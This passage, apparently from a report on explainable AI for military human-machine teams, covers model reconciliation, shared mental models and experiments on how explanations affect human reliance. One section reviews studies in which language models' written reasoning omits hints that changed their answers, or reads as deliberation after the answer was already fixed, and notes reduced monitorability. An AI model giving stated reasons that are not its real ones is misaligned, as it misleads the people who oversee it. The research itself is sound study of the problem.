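A minimal explanation can stop working when the person learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a robot that may topple over if it moves without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. The robot plans to pick up a block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down, but its user can't see why it needs to tuck its arm. The shortest complete explanation is that the arm must be tucked before a move. If the user later learns that the torso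 must also be down, but doesn't know that tucking lowers it, the plan will seem to lack a step. A slightly longer explanation would avoid this by telling her that tucking lowers the torso and that the torso must be down before a move. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction to the person's model can undo it.

Monotonic explanations suit a long working relationship, such as the one between an officer and a subordinate, but they can take much longer to compute. Even minimally complete explanations can be slow to find. The program starts from the human's model, tries changes to it, makes a new plan in each altered model and stops when its own plan is optimal there. Ten differences between the human's model and its own give 1,024 possible models. On one block-stacking test problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours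 with ten.

How much the receiver gains from the search depends on the task. In the block-stacking problems, a complete explanation needed two or three of the ten differences. In a set of delivery problems, it needed at least four of the five, so the machine could have sent all five without searching.

A machine can also avoid the need for an explanation by doing what the person expects. The captain's vehicle could take the forest road and report only that the bridge is down. This would shorten the message by one item but add six minutes to the journey.

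### How people responded

In a follow-up also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in a mock search-and-rescue operation. A robot works inside a damaged building, and a human commander outside has a map from before the disaster. The researchers ran two studies, one about giving explanations and one about receiving them.

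In the study of giving explanations, 22 people played the robot, not counting five whose data the researchers discarded because they had misread the instructions. Each participant explained 12 plans by annotating the commander's outdated map. The researchers asked twelve participants to show that each plan was correct and optimal, and this group mostly gave every difference between the commander's map and their own. The researchers gave the other ten the same task but also asked them to use as little information as possible, and most of that group's explanations were minimally complete. People therefore do produce such explanations without prompting from an algorithm, at least when told to be brief. But participants were more confident that map changes were necessary for an explanation than that they were sufficient. Many added notes in their own words, and some compared the plan's cost with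 that of the alternatives.

In the study of receiving explanations, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, the robot proposed a route, and participants judged whether it was the best route or merely one that would work. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Skipping a map did not change the score. The researchers also warned of a 400-point penalty for accepting an impossible route, although no route was impossible. Each participant received $10 plus a score-based bonus of up to $10. When someone asked for an explanation of the robot's best plan, the program randomly selected a minimally complete explanation, a full list of differences, or a list restricted to actions in the plan.

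Participants who asked for an explanation "overwhelmingly" judged the plan correctly. They usually did so even when the restricted list could not prove that the plan was best, which suggests they could tell a complete case from an incomplete one. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown.

The study also measured the trade-off between explaining a plan and doing what the person expects. On average, the robot's own best plans had a cost of 5.5 and took 2.5 map changes to explain. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and took one change. Plans that already looked optimal on the participant's map needed no explanation but had a cost of 16, almost three times that of the best plans.

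The evidence is encouraging but limited. After a minimally complete explanation or a full list, the correct answer was always that the robot's plan was the best, so participants who simply trusted the robot would have scored as well as those who checked. The cases with restricted lists are more informative because the correct answer varied. Every group received explanations, so we can't tell how much they improved people's judgement. The two models differed only in the map, and a blocked corridor is easy to draw. It would be harder to show a commander that she had misunderstood the robot's goal. The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile, since 27 people with 12 maps each make 324 trials, but the analysis of requests covers 447.

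Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the robot's plan was already optimal on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attributed this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to people not being optimal planners. The formula assumes that they are, because it counts an explanation as complete once π is the best plan in the updated model, whether or not the person can work that out. The captain can compare four routes in her head, but with four hundred she could accept every correction and still not see why the vehicle's route is the fastest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) therefore attributes the need to explain to both the difference between the models and the limits of human inference.

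The machine may not be able to find the best plan either. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether explanation needs optimal plans. It notes that optimal planning is undecidable for hybrid systems, which combine separate steps with continuously changing quantities. This means no algorithm can find the best plan for every such system. A vehicle that burns fuel as it drives between waypoints is a hybrid system, so the strict definition may be impossible to meet for the machines a commander would most want explained.

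### When the machine is wrong about the human's model

Both studies gave the program the human's model. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a robot would have to learn this model, but they assumed it was available so that they could concentrate on generating explanations. *The Emerging Landscape* states that H is therefore only the machine's estimate of the model the person is using.

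In the four-road example, suppose the vehicle's model of the captain's knowledge wrongly includes the news about the bridge. According to that model, she thinks the forest road is best at 14 minutes, and learning about the fallen trees would be enough to make the ridge track her best route. The vehicle therefore tells her only about the trees and treats the explanation as complete. But she still thinks the bridge road takes ten minutes, so the ridge track looks no better to her than before. The explanation fails even though the calculation was correct, and the vehicle cannot detect the failure without feedback.

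Researchers have tried several ways of estimating the person's model. The simplest estimates only what the person expects to happen next. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025), the robot has a list for each user of the actions that would seem normal after each of its own, and it explains itself when its next action is not on the list. Someone who has ordered the robot to clean the kitchen expects it to go there, while someone else in the house may not. The robot can use the list to decide when to explain itself, but not to work out what the surprised person believes.

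*Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps a list of what each user is presumed to know about the robot, such as that it can't reach every object on the table. Each entry fades along a forgetting curve, P = e^(−λt), where P is the probability that the user still remembers the fact, t is the time since the user last heard it, and λ sets the speed of forgetting. If λ is 0.05 per day, P is about 0.70 after a week and 0.22 after 30 days. A language model then shortens the explanation according to what the user probably remembers.

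Gebellí and colleagues tried this with simulated questions to a kitchen robot and a hospital patrol robot. The best version wrote a full explanation and then shortened it, cutting detail only when the user had some related knowledge. But the entries in the memory come from a language model that reads the robot's past explanations and lists what the user "has learned" from them. The program therefore treats whatever the robot has told a user as understood, which Abbass and colleagues warn against, and a user who did not understand an explanation but didn't say so would get a shorter one next time.

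Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025), in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*, ask the person instead. Their program, Persona, spreads probability over many candidate versions of the human's model and revises it during an argument. A candidate is a list of which claims the person takes to be true, so three claims make eight candidates. After each argument A, the person rates her confidence in it, and the program converts the rating into a probability p. For every candidate m in which A's premises are true, the new probability is

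new P(m) = p × old P(m) ÷ (total old P of all candidates in which A's premises are true)

The remaining candidates share 1 − p in the same way. In Tang and colleagues' example, all eight candidates start at 0.125, and the person gives the program's argument a confidence of 0.6. Adjusting for the way people distort probabilities raises this to 0.67. The two candidates that fit the argument rise to 0.335 each, and the other six fall to 0.055 each. The person then makes a counterargument with a probability of 0.9, and the two candidates that fit it rise to 0.45 each.

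This is close to the formula missing from the editorial, but it has a different purpose. After each update, the probabilities of the candidates that fit the argument add up to exactly p, whatever they were before. The program accepts the person's latest rating as given. It can track her confidence through her ratings, but it can't predict how new evidence will change that confidence, which a sender choosing between two explanations would want to know.

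Tang and colleagues recruited 200 people and analysed data from 184. Each argued with a program for up to five rounds about whether an imaginary venue suited a company outing, and ranked four views of the venue after every round. The method being tested, Persona, estimated from earlier rounds how each person distorted probabilities, and used this to predict their next ranking. It predicted rankings better than two older methods did. It also did better than simpler versions of itself in rounds two to four, but the difference in round five was not statistically significant. For estimating how strongly people believed particular arguments, the personal adjustment did not significantly improve on the plain update. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking people how confident they are. That was easy in an online study where participants picked their counterarguments from a list of three,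 but an officer in the middle of an operation won't have time to rate every message on a five-point scale.

### Letting the person's question reveal the gap

A machine may not need the whole of H if the person's question shows where the two models differ. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. A user who asks why the robot can't grasp the greenish cup evidently thinks the robot can see one. A language model matches her words to the robot's own labels, such as "green_mug". The program then checks whether the robot has this kind of object in its model, whether the action is already possible, whether the robot can currently see the object, and whether some precondition is unmet. It bases its explanation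 on the check that accounts for the problem.

The user can also dispute an explanation. If the robot explains that it can't open a drawer because the drawer is already open, she can reply that it is closed, and the robot corrects its own model. In the original version of model reconciliation, only the person's model changed. A commander would want the option to correct the robot, but also some protection against misusing it, because a captain who wrongly insists that the bridge is standing could cause her vehicle to drive into the river.

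Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 short episodes, running each three times. It was right every time about objects missing from the robot's view, roughly 79 per cent of the time about unmet preconditions, and 78 per cent of the time when it suggested how to recover. Many of the mistakes about preconditions came from odd labels. The robot's database listed a kitchen cabinet under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes misread as a bag. Adding a glossary of such terms raised accuracy on preconditions from 79 to 92 per cent.

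A language model that saw the camera picture but not the robot's models did considerably worse, which suggests that the explanations drew on the robot's actual state and were not just plausible guesses from the scene. However, one of the researchers graded the answers together with the language model that had produced them, and no outside users have tried the system. The system also relies on the person to ask, and the captain who wrongly believes that her vehicle is on the bridge road has no reason to do so.

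Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, propose a way round this. Their robot also predicts what the person will do, and speaks up when she does something else. They don't assume that either side starts out right, so they look for explanations in both directions. These should minimise the sum of the distance between what the person expects the robot to do and what it intends to do, and the distance between what the robot expects the person to do and what she intends to do. A language model uses the conversation to infer which facts each side lacks. After an update, the robot asks the person to restate what it has told her, much as an officer asks a subordinate for a back brief. They outline an experiment in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party, each missing different facts, but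 report no results.

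## Why people and machines do not share a picture of the task by default

Model reconciliation corrects specific differences between a person's and a machine's picture of the task, such as when the captain hasn't heard that a bridge has fallen. Two officers in the same battalion have fewer differences to correct because they learned the same procedures and have worked together before. A machine has no such history with its commander, so the two can predict different outcomes from the same true statement.

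### How people learn to predict one another

Psychologists explain good teamwork partly by shared mental models, meaning knowledge of the task, roles and teammates that overlaps enough for members to predict one another. A standard source is Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse's *Shared mental models in expert team decision making* (1993). The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* credits them with distinguishing taskwork from teamwork. Taskwork covers the job itself, such as how deep a stream a vehicle can cross, while teamwork covers roles and the flow of information, such as whether the driver or the vehicle's commander decides to turn back.

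Bisbey and colleagues write in the *Journal of Expertise* that nurses and physicians in a surgical team with a shared model anticipate each other's needs and know whom to turn to when a problem arises. Teams without one may miss the signs of a problem, skip steps or communicate inefficiently. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) group military teams with medical ones because members of both depend heavily on one another and have little time.

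In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), 56 pairs of undergraduates flew missions in a flight-combat simulation. Each student separately compared aspects of the work two at a time, and the researchers used these comparisons to measure how similar the partners' mental models were. Pairs with more similar models of either the task or the team went on to work together better and perform better. This is only a correlation among students, but it is consistent with what armies have long assumed about teams.

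A related idea in linguistics and psychology is common ground, the mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people hold. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, give the example of two pianists playing a duet, who must play the same piece and match each other's entrances, tempo and loudness. A later chapter, *Common ground*, points out that people act together on what they think they share. They can be wrong about this and may not notice until one of them does something unexpected. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, say that participants in any joint activity must be able to predict one another's attitudes and actions.

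Common training helps soldiers predict one another, but it is not always enough. In 2003, an American A-10 aircraft attacked US Marines at Nasiriyah. A paper on how soldiers and machines might share command work (Madison, McDowell and colleagues, 2025) traces this friendly-fire incident to confusion among units that had relied on radio without face-to-face briefings.

People also fill gaps by inferring what others believe, want and intend, an ability called theory of mind, and they do this with machines too. Verhagen and colleagues give the example of a robot entering a burning house. An onlooker may suppose that it aims to save a victim and so expect it to come out with someone, but if its task is to map the fire, it will come out alone.

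### Six differences

Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019) warn in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, that human teams should be treated only as a metaphor for teams of people and machines. People and machines differ in at least six ways, each of which can make a true explanation fail.

A machine represents the world formally, for example with if–then rules, probabilities or an optimisation program, while people also use rules of thumb, emotion and mental images. Suppose the captain's vehicle explains that it took the ridge track because that was the safest route. Its model defines the safest route as the one with the lowest total risk. The ridge track has one exposed stretch with a 10 per cent chance of losing the vehicle, while the valley road has twenty stretches with a 1 per cent chance each, or about 18 per cent in total. The captain thinks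 of a safe route as one with no very dangerous stretch, so she now expects the vehicle to avoid exposed ground, but it will cross exposed ground again whenever that lowers the total risk.

Background knowledge matters because every explanation leaves things out. If the vehicle reports that it is waiting because there are people on the road, the captain may remember that it is market day, know the crowd will be there until dusk, and expect the vehicle to turn round. The vehicle's software has no information about markets and predicts that the road will clear in a few minutes, as it usually does, so the vehicle keeps waiting.

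People and machines also make different mistakes. According to Barnes and colleagues, rules of thumb can mislead people even when they have the right information. A machine calculates exactly, but its answer is only as good as its formal method and its limited knowledge of the real world. Suppose the vehicle explains that it stopped because it detected a man 200 metres away in poor light. A soldier who could do that would very likely see a man ten metres away at noon, so the captain expects the vehicle to stop for him as well. But if the nearer man is carrying a large sheet of plywood, and nothing in the training data looked like that, the vehicle may drive on.

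Because the vehicle can change its plans faster than the captain reads its messages, an explanation can be true when sent and out of date when read. At 10:00 the vehicle reports that it is taking the ridge track because the bridge is down. At 10:01 it receives news of a usable ford and changes its route. The captain opens the first message at 10:04 and sends an escort to the ridge. Differences in memory can also leave the vehicle following an outdated order. It may explain, correctly, that it is avoiding the farm lane because she ordered it to. She gave that order three weeks ago, for the day of a funeral, and has forgotten it. A lieutenant would have let the order lapse, and she expects the same of the vehicle.

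Barnes and colleagues illustrate how language can be misunderstood with the instruction to "put a glass of water down". A person looks for a table, but a robot that follows the words literally might drop the glass or leave it on the floor. Military terms can also cause confusion. Suppose a vehicle reports that it is holding at the bridge because the road ahead is blocked. Its developers use "hold" to mean stop and wait, but to an infantry officer, holding a bridge means keeping it from the enemy. She expects the vehicle to stay there all night, but it leaves as soon as the road clears. Engineers can reduce such errors with a restricted vocabulary for one kind of work, but Barnes and colleagues expect that approach to be brittle in new situations.

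The sixth difference is in working out what the other side believes. Suppose medics have moved a casualty from the north gate of a camp to the south gate, and the vehicle has the new location but the captain doesn't. The vehicle accurately reports that it will be twenty minutes late because the bridge is down, but it doesn't mention the change of gate, so the captain sends a doctor to the north gate while the vehicle drives to the south one. A lieutenant who realised that the captain hadn't heard about the move would have added that he was now heading for the south gate.

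These cases are invented. In most of them, one more sentence from the vehicle would have prevented the misunderstanding, but it is hard to know in advance which sentence is needed. Among people, shared training rules out most misunderstandings before anyone speaks, so the speaker has only a few to anticipate. A designer who can't count on shared training has to anticipate far more.

People and machines can work as a team despite their differences. After a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, people searched the site with dogs and drones. The National Academies' committee uses this case to argue that a dog or a drone can be an important part of a response team without searching as a person would. A handler can't smell what the dog smells, but knows what the dog does when it finds someone. Barnes and colleagues likewise ask only that people and machines have some overlapping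 knowledge of each other's roles.

A dog handler has months to learn the animal's habits, and those habits last. Madison and colleagues point out that a machine that keeps learning can change its behaviour, which makes it harder to maintain an accurate shared mental model. An operator may spend a month learning that her vehicle stops at wire fences before a software update makes it drive through them.

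### Four receivers of the same explanation

People also differ from one another. Suppose a vehicle carrying a casualty leaves the direct road because the road passes a hospital, and arrives twenty minutes late. At least four people may want to know why, and each has a different decision to make.

| Receiver | Decision | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Whether to send the vehicle on similar missions | When it will make such detours and how much time they cost |
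| Operator | Whether to take over now | What it is doing, what it will do next and how certain its position is |
| Engineer | Whether to change the software | Sensor records, software version and enough detail to reproduce the detour |
| Legal adviser | Whether the vehicle's rules and conduct were lawful | Which restriction applied, who approved it and how the vehicle identified the hospital |

Verhagen and colleagues discuss a distinction by Walmsley that helps to sort these needs. Functional transparency covers how a system works, either in general or in a single decision. Outward transparency covers its relations with developers and users, including the reasons for design choices and the system's known limits. The operator mostly needs to understand the single decision, while the commander mostly needs to understand how the system behaves in general. The legal adviser needs outward transparency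 as well, because the answer to the adviser's question depends partly on what people decided before the vehicle set off.

US Army lawyers already review rules of engagement for consistency with the law of armed conflict. Madison and colleagues recall the 2015 American air strike in Kunduz that killed 42 people at a Doctors Without Borders hospital, which US forces had mistaken for a Taliban target. If a machine had helped identify the target in such a case, a lawyer would need to know what the identification was based on and who had confirmed it, but an operator with seconds to act could not use most of that information.

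The same sentence could also mislead all four in different ways. If the vehicle reports "road avoided, protected site", the lawyer may conclude that the vehicle can recognise a hospital, when the engineer knows that it only checks a list of coordinates. The commander may conclude that the vehicle will never approach a hospital, and decide not to use it to take casualties to one.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

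The explanations discussed so far have been true, but that is harder to assume when a language model writes them. Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. It looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and they have several ways to test this.

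In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. He gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. One kind of hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, and another presented it as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the wrong answer it suggested. This happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text. He then had another language model judge whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

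The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 69.7 per cent of the cases where the hint had apparently changed the answer, and omitted it in more than 3,000 others. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for the least faithful model to 89.9 per cent for the most faithful, and model size explained little of the difference. Hints about unauthorised access to the answer key had the highest rate, at 79.4 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent for a professor's opinion and 35.5 per cent for a supposed earlier answer.

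The exact figures are uncertain. A second method of judging the same cases gave 82.6 per cent overall, and Young compared the two methods with each other but did not check them against human judgements. Some models may also have switched to the suggested answer by chance, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge. Chance switches would matter most for the hint about an earlier answer, which produced only 650 switches.

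A commander is more likely to read the final answer than the reasoning before it, and so may not see that the hint influenced the answer. Using a rougher keyword count, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out.

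Suppose the captain mentions in passing that she has always liked the ridge track, and this leads a language model to choose it. The model's message gives the fallen bridge as the reason. The bridge is down, so she will find nothing wrong if she checks the message. She will then expect the vehicle to use the bridge once engineers have rebuilt it, but the vehicle may keep taking the ridge track.

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that swapped the order of two things, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" They asked 15 models each question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did far better on one version than the other and its errors matched a general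 lean towards yes or no on that type of question.

In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India was south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no 198 times out of 200, reasoning from the hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no 126 times out of 200. In the response that Arcuschin and colleagues print, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument might seem acceptable on its own, but no consistent rule would produce both.

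The rates were low, from 0.04 per cent of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, and these models are now old. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that changing the wording might simply lead a model to recall different facts, but they found traces of the lean in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined when a model settles on its answer. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activity partway through the reasoning. They also had a second language model read the text up to the same point and judge whether the reasoning had reached an answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before the second model can find one in the text, the text in between reads like deliberation even though the first model has already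 settled on its answer.

This happened mostly on easy questions. Boppana and colleagues measured how differently the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, with a figure near zero meaning that they rose together. For the model DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 0.417 on questions that mainly need recall and 0.012 on graduate-level science questions. For GPT-OSS-120B it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its reasoning on hard questions was less open to a reader than DeepSeek-R1's. The text changed course almost only in responses where the probe also registered a large shift, which suggests that these changes reflected real uncertainty. Multiple-choice questions differ greatly from route planning, but if the pattern carries over, a commander will learn least from written deliberation about the routine decisions that a vehicle makes so often.

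Some evidence is more favourable. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models state the cues that influenced them significantly better than models without such training. But faithfulness does not improve with every new model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning roughly that an observer is less able to detect what it is doing from its reasoning and behaviour.

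A chain of thought can therefore be useful evidence about a machine even when it is not a reliable account of the machine's reasons. A commander who wants to know whether the machine chose the detour because of the bridge would do better to have someone change the bridge's status in a simulation and see whether the route changes.

### Whether language models close the gap

Barnes and colleagues were writing in 2019, with the speech systems Siri and Alexa in mind. Today's language models have arguably picked up much of the vocabulary and background knowledge that earlier machines lacked, because they were trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

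This reply is good on language and fair on background knowledge. A current language model usually interprets "put the glass down" as a person would, and can explain what a market day is. Besch and colleagues' robot arm already uses one to interpret its user's requests. But in many robots the language model is added to a separate planner and separate sensors. It can put the planner's output into good English, but the planner still adds up risks and the camera still fails to detect the man with the plywood. Fluent English may even hide those differences, because people are used to fluent speakers who think roughly as they do.

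Researchers disagree more about whether language models can work out what a partner believes. They often test this with a story that psychologists devised for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say Sally will look in the basket. The captain who thinks the casualty is still at the north gate has the same kind of false belief. A harder version of the test asks what one character thinks another believes.

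*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large models such as GPT-4 pass the standard false-belief test. They might have memorised it, since the story appears in many textbooks, so Kosinski (2024) used forty new tasks, written by hand by an assistant who did not know the hypothesis. Models could not have memorised these stories, but they could still have memorised the pattern. Ullman (2023) made small changes to such tasks so that the character no longer had a false belief, for example by putting popcorn labelled "chocolate" in a transparent bag, where anyone looking at it could see the popcorn. Models that had passed the usual version often got the altered one wrong. The 2026 review reports that models also fail to generalise reliably to reworded versions of the harder Sally test.

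According to the review, many of the errors seem to come from a weak grasp of the physical world rather than an inability to represent beliefs. A model trained only on text has had no images of a transparent bag to learn from, for example, and training on images may help. The captain gets the wrong prediction in either case, but the engineer can correct a missing fact more easily than a missing ability. If the model failed to allow for a hill that blocked the captain's radio, the engineer can add radio coverage to its map.

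The written tests also leave out much of what a subordinate has to do. The model reads a story that states who saw what, and then answers a question about Sally's belief. In the field, the machine would have to find out for itself which messages the captain had received, and nobody would ask it where she thought the casualty was. Researchers have begun to move beyond such stories. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) uses problems in which players must coordinate on what others know, and *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) evaluates models as they interact with people. A model could answer every question about Sally correctly and still leave the south gate out of its report to the captain, because a request for the arrival time includes no question about her beliefs.

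## What experiments show about explanations and human judgement

Suppose the vehicle does mention the south gate and gives its real reasons in plain English. The captain still has to use that explanation. Many experiments have tested how people use explanations, and the results seem to conflict until one separates four outcomes: the captain may feel that she understands the vehicle; she may be able to predict what it will do; her reliance on it may be calibrated, so that she follows it when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong; and she and the vehicle may do better together than either would alone.

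A person can have any of these without the others. The captain might correctly predict that the vehicle will take the ridge track but not notice that this is a mistake today.

### Feeling that one understands

Most people think they know how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found that people consistently rated their own knowledge lower after trying to explain a device or natural phenomenon.

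Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who had seen explanations from an AI system. Participants played private lenders on an online platform. A program that combined the votes of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of missing a payment. The explanations used Shapley values, which show how much each fact about a borrower contributed to the difference between that borrower's predicted risk and the average. The average risk was 32 per cent, and having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's predicted risk by seven percentage points. The screen showed 16 applicants at a time, with facts that raised their risk marked in red and facts that lowered it in blue.

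Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages. One group of 107 worked alone online, and another group of 40 worked with a researcher present by video.

| Stage | Mean rating, online | Mean rating, supervised |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the program works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
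| After answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their scores | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The online participants answered an average of 2.66 out of eight questions correctly, and the supervised participants 2.85. Guessing would have averaged 1.86. After seeing their scores, the online participants rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

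This result is about the gap between what people thought they understood and what they could do. Everyone had seen the explanations before the test, so the result doesn't show that the explanations failed to help people predict the program. The questions were also demanding, since most asked for the predicted risk to within a band of 20 percentage points.

That gap matters for the back brief, which assumes that restating something exposes what the speaker has missed. Among the supervised participants, 48 per cent lowered their rating after writing down how the program worked. Only 25 per cent of the online participants did, and the drop in their average was not statistically significant. The supervised group wrote for about 11 minutes and the online group for less than seven, so restating may reveal little to someone who hurries. Answering the questions didn't lower the average rating in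 either group until people saw their scores. A commander who wants to know whether an operator understands a vehicle should therefore ask for predictions and then let the operator see what the vehicle does.

### Predicting the machine

Some kinds of transparency help people predict a machine. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues' *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), 3,800 people in four experiments priced New York flats with the help of a statistical model. The model used either two facts about each flat, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. Participants saw either the formula, with the weight it gave to each fact, or only the resulting price. Within each experiment, almost all of the model's prices stayed the same however the researchers presented it, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

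In the first experiment, 1,250 people priced 12 flats. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-fact formula guessed the model's predictions more accurately than anyone else, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw only the prices from the eight-fact model. On ordinary flats, the model was more accurate than the people using it, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates. People who saw the formula reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model on a five-point scale, but this had no detectable effect on their estimates and did not recur in the second experiment.

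The last flat was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, or $1.05 million for all three, which made the predicted price far too high. Although the formula revealed the cause of the error, people who saw it stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

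Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from noticing when a flat was unusual. In the third experiment, participants priced every flat themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than people who saw one in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a message that the flat was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. The eight-fact formula was the worst presentation in the first two experiments, and people who saw it were worse at predicting the model's prices than people who saw no formula.

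A participant needed to know the formula to predict the model's price, but to notice that the price was wrong, she needed to know something about flats and think of it at the right moment. Matt Turek of DARPA describes a similar case in the slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare built a program that looked for collapsed lungs in medical images and explained each decision with similar images from its training. Radiologists could predict the program's decision better than they could tell whether the patient had the condition. A commander in their position would know what her machine was about to do but not whether to stop it.

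### Accepting good advice and bad

Many earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone was more accurate in those studies than the person and the AI together, so an explanation that merely made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their scores.

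Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and, after screening, had about 100 in each condition. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence level. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for an answer to the logic question.

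On the beer review task, people who saw the program's recommendation and confidence figure were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for people who also saw highlights for the recommended answer. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either. Having a researcher choose the highlights instead of the program also did not help significantly.

The averages hid two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose an AI gives 84 right recommendations and 16 wrong ones. If an explanation leads someone to accept two more of the right ones and two more of the wrong ones, her score stays the same, although she now accepts an additional eighth of the wrong ones. Both kinds of error count equally in a quiz, but when an AI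 is identifying targets, accepting a wrong identification may do far more harm than rejecting a right one.

Explanations of this kind persuade partly because they show only the evidence for one side. A book review may begin with praise and end by warning readers not to buy the book. If the AI recommends "positive" and highlights the praise, the person judging the review may stop reading before the warning. Bansal and colleagues tried to prevent this by also highlighting the evidence for the other answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The added highlights gave them a reason to doubt the recommendation, but they still had to work out the right answer.

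Participants liked these balanced explanations. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw the version written by a researcher rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the AI's confidence. On logic questions, the figures were 63 and 45 per cent. A supplier who tested an explanation by surveying users would report a success, even though accuracy had not changed significantly.

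### What it costs to check

Explanations often fail to stop people accepting wrong answers. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that this happens because people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking. An explanation should therefore help when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

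In five studies with 731 people, researchers used mazes to test whether explanations affect overreliance on AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one of them, with 80 per cent accuracy. As an explanation, some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted.

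On small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. On large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. When the researchers gave the same path in words ("left, up, right"), overreliance was no lower than with no explanation, because following the directions square by square was hard work. In another version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. In a separate study with 114 people, raising the bonus for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

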